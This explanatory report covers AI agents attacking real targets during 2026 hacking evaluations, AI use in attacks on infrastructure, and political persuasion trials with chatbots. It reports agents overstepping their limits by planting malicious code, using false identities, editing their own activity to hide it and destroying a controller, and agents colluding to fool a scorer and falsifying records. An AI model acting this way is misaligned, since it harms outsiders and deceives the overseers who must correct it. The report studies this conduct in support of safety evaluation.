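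Even a failed attack can cause trouble in a plant because, as Sabin notes, industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. Forescout saw more serious damage when it asked Claude to extend its attack on the PLC. One of the programs Claude tried wrote to the wrong part of the device's memory and permanently destroyed the controller. Nobody had asked Claude to do this, and it required no knowledge of any industrial process. In a plant, the result might have been a brief stoppage or a dangerous one, depending on what the PLC was running and whether the safety system worked. Forescout considers this kind of mistake by an authorized agent a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller.

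## Agents that attacked real targets without being asked

The tests described so far measured whether a model could carry out an attack that evaluators requested. Some of the best evidence on propensity, or how often models attack without being asked, came by accident in July 2026, when agents working on hacking exercises attacked real people and companies.

### AISI's July incident

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It put seven models through them in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview, was responsible for most of them:

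| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to attacking real targets unasked, a split as uneven as nine runs to one would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single Mythos 5 agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

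That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created several false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

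The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full ability. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

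### Why Mythos 5 did it

In August, AISI said the agent had acted this way because it was trying to complete its task. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The error can't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent did the same thing with the instructions it needed.

In October, AISI (2026) added that alignment failures had contributed, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. The evidence is in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, observed Mythos 5 in it, and asked the model about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said,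 when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

That last finding makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation, though what a model says when questioned may not match the reasoning behind its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results with other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

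Anthropic similarly changed its mind about four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

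In the most worrying of the four cases, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

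Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented this attack, but is less likely to have stopped Mythos 5, which found reasons to disregard most of the evidence that it was harming outsiders.

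### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was much larger, and the agents worked together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

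In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

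Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted a general way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained access to private databases and code, and shared some of what they found. OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents expected, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

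An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

The attackers included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack. This figure shows how readily an agent would join once others were already attacking, but not how likely agents in general are to attack a company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total, and agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board.

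The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. Mythos 5 attempted social engineering later that month. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

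About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and other automatic checks, and seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Some also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This may be because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators did not examine the training.

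About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. These shares don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to attack, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had also agreed with OpenAI not to examine several questions, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

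### How propensity differs from ability

Incidents like these can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor way to measure how often it happens. AISI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, in which other language models simulated the whole scenario so that nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI instructed Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, and again switched off the misuse filters.

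GPT-6 Astra created false identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. It carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd. UK AISI also found a lower rate for the older GPT-5.5.

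Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, although their scores on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks were only six points apart. Ability may still explain part of the difference, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and Astra is much better at long attacks, as its results on Zero Energy showed.

Anthropic's results separate propensity from ability more clearly. In a replication of a flawed hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models are presumably at least as capable overall, so propensity can fall without a loss of ability. A company that tested only ability would miss this improvement and would have missed much of the deterioration in Astra.

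Propensity also depends heavily on the situation. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is consistent with AISI's result, because a model can obey most restrictions more often and still do worse in one kind of hacking exercise.

The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models may also be misleading. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If the models are only recognising tests, their lower rates are weak evidence of how they would treat a real company.

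### Loss of control, or bad test conditions?

Some people take the July incidents as early evidence of loss of control. The agents took harmful actions that nobody had requested, often after noting that these were out of bounds, and they found ways to cooperate that their developer had not intended. OpenAI's first attempt to stop this also failed. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and wiped the messages they had left, but agents were communicating again within about a day of it restarting its experiments.

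The behaviour has appeared in more than one developer's models and in more than one test. A week before the AISI incident was discovered, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further incidents on the same day as AISI.

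Others blame the test conditions. The models had instructions to hack something, many had tasks they could not complete as intended, their usual filters were off, and they could reach the internet. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. Its tests suggest that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

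The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. One long-standing fear about losing control of AI is that an agent will pursue an assigned goal by harmful means, even if it has no goal of its own. But AISI could still end every run within an hour, so the July incident there falls well short of the self-maintaining agent that Dubber and Lazar describe. The main disagreement is about how often similar conditions arise outside tests.

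If the conditions explain most of the behaviour, attacks by ordinary office or coding agents should be very rare, and clear limits and working filters should make them rarer still. If the main cause is a general tendency to put the task ahead of everything else, such attacks should also occur in everyday work. Office agents often have internet access and saved passwords, and their users sometimes give them tasks that turn out to be impossible. Filters designed to detect hacking might miss an agent that misuses a password it already has.

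The best evidence for expecting few attacks is Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which included many tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. It found no incident as severe as the four already known, all from hacking exercises. However, Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring answer, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. Only 9.2 million transcripts looked suspicious enough for a second stage of review. Even if all of those had resembled ordinary use, finding no incidents would still be consistent with a rate of one in 3 million. At that rate, a service handling 30 million agent tasks a day could have ten such incidents daily.

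A better test would give agents impossible tasks unrelated to hacking, leave the usual filters on, and make a harmful shortcut available. The results would be much better evidence of how agents behave in ordinary deployment than those of another hacking exercise.

Neither the AISI agents nor those that attacked Hugging Face targeted a utility or sought physical harm, and doing so would not have helped them with their tasks. The more plausible danger for a water or electricity company is indirect. Malicious code that an agent plants in widely used software could reach the company's computers, or an agent doing authorised work there could meet an obstacle and try something reckless. Forescout's ruined controller shows that an agent can destroy industrial equipment without intending to.

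## AI in real attacks on infrastructure

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some criminals and governments target power and water systems, and several have used AI in real attacks. In the main public cases where investigators have established a role for AI, the attackers broke into computers, stole data or prepared for later attacks. Nobody has established that AI played any part in the cases where plants flooded, food spoiled or a generator stopped.

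| Case | What AI did | Evidence of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Most of the hands-on hacking | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model | Spying and data theft |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Planned, wrote tools, found a possible way into the plant | The attacker's files | Data theft |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Ran repeated attacks over four days | The attackers' files | Data theft |
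| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | Statement by five federal agencies | Preparation for later attacks |
| Swiss organisations, November 2026 | Assisted in five attacks | Statement by the national cyber agency | Four break-ins |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Nothing established | None | Flooding, low pressure, boil-water notices |
| British generator, July 2026 | Nothing established | None | Four-day shutdown |
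| European refrigeration, October–November 2026 | Nothing established | None | Spoiled food |

### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025), the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and considered it the first recorded campaign that AI carried out largely by itself. Anthropic estimated that AI agents executed 80–90% of the tactical operations, a figure that *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) repeats.

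The attackers used Anthropic's own model, so there is little doubt that AI did much of the work. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that researchers questioned the campaign's autonomy because it had still needed significant human work. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem. The Blaze's *AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* explains that Claude sometimes hallucinated, for example by providing information that was already public, and that the attackers had to check all of its reported findings.

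The estimate also depends on what Anthropic counted. If an agent performs nine routine steps and a person makes the one decision about whom to attack, AI has executed 90% of the operations, but the person is still in charge. Anthropic could see the work done through Claude but presumably not what the attackers did elsewhere, so AI's true share may be lower.

### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented case at a utility is the January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage company serving Monterrey, part of the wider breach of Mexican government agencies. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. They asked Dragos to analyse the utility intrusion, and Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly AI-written malicious scripts.

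The attacker had already broken into the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server connecting the office network to the industrial systems and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude then researched the server product and directed two rounds of automated login attempts. Both failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or could see into the utility's industrial operations.

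Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line script that it kept improving in response to the attacker's feedback. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The methods were all publicly known, and AI's contribution was to do in hours what would normally take days or weeks. The human attacker chose the victims, assigned the work and decided when to give up on the gateway.

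Dragos found no new industrial capabilities in current models. It also wrote that public discussion had in some cases "amplified fear and hype" about AI agents disrupting infrastructure by themselves. Its investigators had not seen any attacker with that level of capability.

Claude's discovery was unprompted only in a limited sense, because the attacker had asked for a broad search of a water company's network, where an industrial gateway is a natural thing to find. The discovery could still matter a great deal. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers specialise in office systems than in industrial ones. An AI model that identifies industrial systems for these attackers could lead many more of them to target those systems, even if it can't yet help them work out what to do there.

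Dragos sells software that monitors industrial networks and advertises it alongside the report. Alarm would help sell that software, which makes the company's remark about hype more credible. Its advice deserves more caution, because Dragos argues that firewalls, updates and strong passwords are increasingly insufficient without monitoring, yet the attack in Monterrey failed at a login page. Its judgment about capabilities also covers only the models of early 2026, which were much weaker than those that met every objective in Booz Allen's mock factory that autumn.

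Others in the region worked the same way as the Monterrey attacker. Trend Micro identified two apparently separate groups, one using Spanish and the other Portuguese, that used AI agents to run intrusions against governments and financial organisations in several Latin American countries.

### Open-source agents in Taiwan

Anthropic could watch the attackers because they were using its service. In early July 2026, other attackers avoided such monitoring by building a system from publicly available models and open-source agent software, according to SecurityBrief Asia, and used it against Taiwan's government. The Israeli security company Dream later found an archive of about 1,400 of their files.

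Over about four days, the system launched 12 waves of attacks, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents broke into 85 employees' accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Dream itself called the attack "near-autonomous". It thought the attackers had done a lot of careful work beforehand to adapt the system to its task and tune how the agents coordinated and made decisions.

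The attackers then moved on to a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Dream describes the attackers as "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reported that the attackers had compromised all seven companies, but Dream's published wording doesn't support that, because a scan may find no way in.

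It is also unclear whether a person or the agents chose the energy companies. Dream wrote that "the attacker" expanded the operation, which could mean either. If the agents chose them, the campaign reached the top of the autonomy scale, where AI picks its own targets. Most of the evidence comes from the system's own records of its work, and the espionage case showed that such records can contain false claims of success. Dream does, however, regard the break-ins at government systems as confirmed.

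### American water systems and the Siemens warning

The most disruptive attacks of the summer began to come to light in Minnesota on 26 July. State officials said attackers had targeted industrial equipment at more than 30 water systems there (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Utilities in at least 11 other states reported similar intrusions. CISA counted over 100 systems targeted in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*).

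The attacks flooded wastewater plants, reduced water pressure at taps, and led some authorities to tell customers to boil their water, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand. But Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, described the disruption as limited and the boil-water notices as precautionary. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so CISA's figure is about one in 1,500.

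These attackers went after more than 100 targets within a month, although GovAI considers coordination on that scale the main obstacle to a catastrophic blackout. Most or all of the victims had PLCs connected to the internet, so the attackers didn't need the separate intrusion and long preparation that GovAI has in mind. Attacking many places at once is evidently much easier when the targets share a simple weakness and the attacker will settle for crude disruption.

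On 17 August, CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence that AI was used in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers had default or weak passwords, which attackers can usually get past without AI.

Two days later, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in sectors including energy, water and chemicals. Some of the controller models at risk were designed for safety functions. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and refining their tools to disrupt operations later. They did not name the attackers or attribute the July disruption to AI-written scripts.

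The connection between the Siemens activity and the water attacks is an inference. According to The Next Web, former FBI analyst Cynthia Kaiser thought the Siemens activity continued attacks on PLCs that she suspected were linked to Iran. If so, the people behind the water attacks had AI-written scripts by mid-August. That makes it more likely that they also had the scripts in July, but doesn't establish that they used them.

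The agencies also said that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. They supported this claim of uplift with no comparison to attackers working without AI. The claim is plausible because the scripts relied on public information about known weaknesses, so writing them was much easier than the task that took Forescout's researchers and Claude several days. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers used to need the device itself or long study of its manuals.

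Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, told Greig that the activity was the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half is easy once the first is done. Assante and Lee would disagree if the aim were to damage a particular machine in a planned way. The events of July support Proctor's view for attackers who only want to flood a plant or cut the pressure.

### A British generator and European refrigerators

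A cyberattack also shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. The British government confirmed that an attack had affected "a small-scale energy generator" (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). It denied any risk to the wider system and has not formally blamed anyone.

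The Financial Times identified the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high or the wind is weak. A government source called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". By comparison, Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that saboteurs who physically attacked a substation near Cologne that summer knocked out 4,200 MW of generation, yet Germany's wider supply remained stable.

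Sabin's article included the British plant under a headline about AI "supercharging" attacks on utilities. Mueller told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents. To conclude that AI helped shut down the plant, a reader would have to accept both that link and Kaiser's link between the water attacks and the Siemens scripts, then assume that the attackers were already using AI in July and used it on this target. Nobody has publicly identified the devices the attackers reached.

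The attacks on refrigeration in October and November did more visible damage. On the night of 11 October, attackers interfered with refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, and one shop's units reached around 50°C. Three weeks later they attacked food retailers in at least seven other countries. They also tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French blood service, where independent monitoring saved the stock. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* calls the method "trivial", because the systems were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords, so anyone who found them could have done the same.

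Attackers were disrupting water and power well before AI agents could help them much, as the 2015 blackout in Ukraine shows. An attack on a Danish water company in 2024 left some houses without water, according to Newsday. A rise in such attacks is therefore weak evidence of AI use. For a rise in the summer of 2026, the war with Iran is an obvious alternative explanation, since Iran stepped up its attacks on Western countries after the American and Israeli air strikes began in February.

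### Break-ins in Switzerland

On 24 November 2026, the Swiss government's National Cyber Security Centre announced the first attacks in Switzerland carried out with an AI agent's assistance. According to the centre's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the victims included infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, and every attack the centre knew of had succeeded. The word "assistance" does not specify how much the agents did by themselves.

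Two days later the count was five attacks, four of which were successful break-ins. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). The Swiss broadcaster SRF named electricity, water and telecommunications as the affected sectors (*Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents*, The News International, 2026). None of the attacks caused significant disruption, according to *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026).

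Victims are more likely to notice a break-in than a failed attempt, so early reports will tend to overstate how often attackers succeed. The change from "every attack" to four in five is a small example. With only five cases, even the corrected figure is a poor guide to how often AI agents succeed.

Florian Schütz, who heads the Swiss agency, emphasised that AI agents can't get into a system that has no flaw. The number of flaws that attackers can use therefore matters, and it can rise even when the percentage of recorded flaws that are exploited stays the same. For example, if researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1% of them each year, the number of exploited flaws would double from 500 to 1,000.

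Even that number is a count of flaws rather than attacks. One exploited flaw might affect three companies or 30,000, and it may have nothing to do with pumps or turbines. Counts of software flaws also leave out weak passwords, which attackers used to get into the French refrigerators and many of the American water systems.

### What the incident record leaves out

Victims have difficulty telling whether an attacker used AI. A script written by a model can look much like one written by a person, and a water company that finds its settings changed has little way of knowing whether the intruder had help from AI. The detailed evidence came instead from Anthropic, which observed its own model, and from researchers who found files that the attackers in Mexico and Taiwan had failed to protect. A careful group running its own model would probably leave neither kind of evidence. The absence of known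 AI use in the water attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the attackers worked without it, and the most skilled attackers are the most likely to be missing from the record.

Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. The shutdown of the British generator stayed out of the news for weeks, and SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* suggests that the authorities wanted it to attract as little attention as possible. The site was also so small that the operator had no legal duty to report the attack. Britain's NCSC dealt with more than 200 attacks on critical national infrastructure in the year to June 2026, according to The Next Web. It does not routinely acknowledge individual incidents, so a count based on news stories would miss nearly all of them.

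Commercial reporting, by contrast, tends to overstate AI's role. Much of the public detail on these cases comes from companies that sell security products or AI models, and they choose which investigations to publish. They have more reason to publish an intrusion in which AI wrote thousands of lines of code than one in which the attacker tried a chatbot and gave up. News outlets can then exaggerate further, as when SecureWorld's headline used "fully autonomous" for the attack that Dream had called "near-autonomous". Accounts also differ on basic numbers. CSIS counts nine Mexican government agencies in the breach that included Monterrey, while Dragos counts 11 organisations plus the utility.

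Attribution is uncertain in most of these cases. For the refrigeration attacks, France formally blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility, and Romania's cyber director did not suspect a state. DomainTools found no independently verified evidence for either the French attribution or the groups' claims. Forecasts of future attacks depend partly on who was responsible. If a government was behind these attacks, they are evidence about the limits of GovAI's argument that fear of retaliation restrains states. If the attackers were a few volunteers using default passwords, retaliation was never likely to deter them, and many other people could do the same.

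## Experiments on AI persuasion and simulated campaigns

Researchers can test AI persuasion on real people, since changing a volunteer's opinion about a policy does little harm. In trials in 2025 and 2026, chatbots substantially shifted the opinions of people paid to discuss a political issue with them. Opinions hardly changed in the one long trial where a chatbot covertly worked its arguments into people's everyday use of it.

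### How a persuasion trial works

Persuasion trials randomly assign participants to two groups and compare how strongly they agree with a position, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for the position, while the control group has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. Because assignment is random, any difference in the groups' average ratings afterwards that is too large to be luck must come from the persuasion.

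An effect of 10 percentage points means that the treatment group's average was 10 points higher than the control group's, for example 60 instead of 50. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, since everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them might have moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were. Some researchers instead report the share of people who support a proposal, in which case a 10-point effect does mean 10 more supporters in every 100 people. Others express the shift in standard deviations, which shows how large it is relative to the initial spread of opinions.

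These trials are good at establishing cause, but the participants have agreed to take part and are usually paid. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure. Such research measures how a conversation affects the people who have it, but not how many people would choose to have it.

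### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trials, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so evidence about adverts and posts may understate how persuasive chatbots can be.

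The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (downloadable models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
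| Information about the person | 0.43 |

A model's size mattered less than what developers did to it afterwards. Among models that AI companies had trained further in their own ways, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The reply-picking method raised the persuasive effect of a downloadable model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg highlighted this result in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Someone running an influence operation therefore doesn't need a leading company's model and can avoid that company's safeguards.

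Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. This supports the doubts that Simon, Altay and Mercier raised in 2023 about personalised misinformation. Appeals to the listener's moral values and long sympathetic listening, which persuasion researchers had recommended for human persuaders, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiments, and 75% among the companies' own models. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't vary the number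 of claims on its own.

The extra claims were also less reliable. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

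The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist using AI therefore has little need to lie, and fact-checkers who removed every false claim would probably leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

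A harder test for AI is a comparison with skilled people who have a strong incentive to win. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models and several kinds of human persuader argue for the same UK policies in text chats. They didn't tell the people being persuaded whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

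The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with about 13 for AI, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. The researchers had also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the best at this task, and the top performers moved opinions by 7.2 points. This comparison is useful because debaters train to win over judges, which may not be the best preparation for chatting with a stranger.

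The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their later results were not significantly better.

The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This supports the idea that the volume of information matters more directly than the earlier correlations did, although the limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims.

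This finding matters for influence operations because much of what fake accounts write is short, and in a brief comment AI may have no advantage over a good human writer. AI would still be far cheaper, and a campaign can run thousands of copies of a model that matches champion debaters, whom it couldn't hire in such numbers.

The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to act. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of 14.7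 pence is better established.

Canvassers may be more persuasive face to face than by typing, and giving away part of a £1 windfall is an easy decision. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked with the AI about Save the Children were no more likely to give generously when they received a second bonus about four and a half months later.

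### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot might try something subtler. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work.

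They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- Covert persuasion: the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
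- Open persuasion: the person used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- Control: the person used the unmodified chatbot and then had a conversation about autumn.

The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as covert persuasion (0.034). Velez and colleagues also asked about a specific payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. On that measure, covert persuasion gained 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21.

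The 21 points can't be compared directly with the 13 points that AI achieved against the debaters, because the two figures use different units. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used for their main result, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points. That is 12% of the scale's length, close to the 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects of an open conversation were therefore similar across the trials, even though the trials took place in different countries and used different models.

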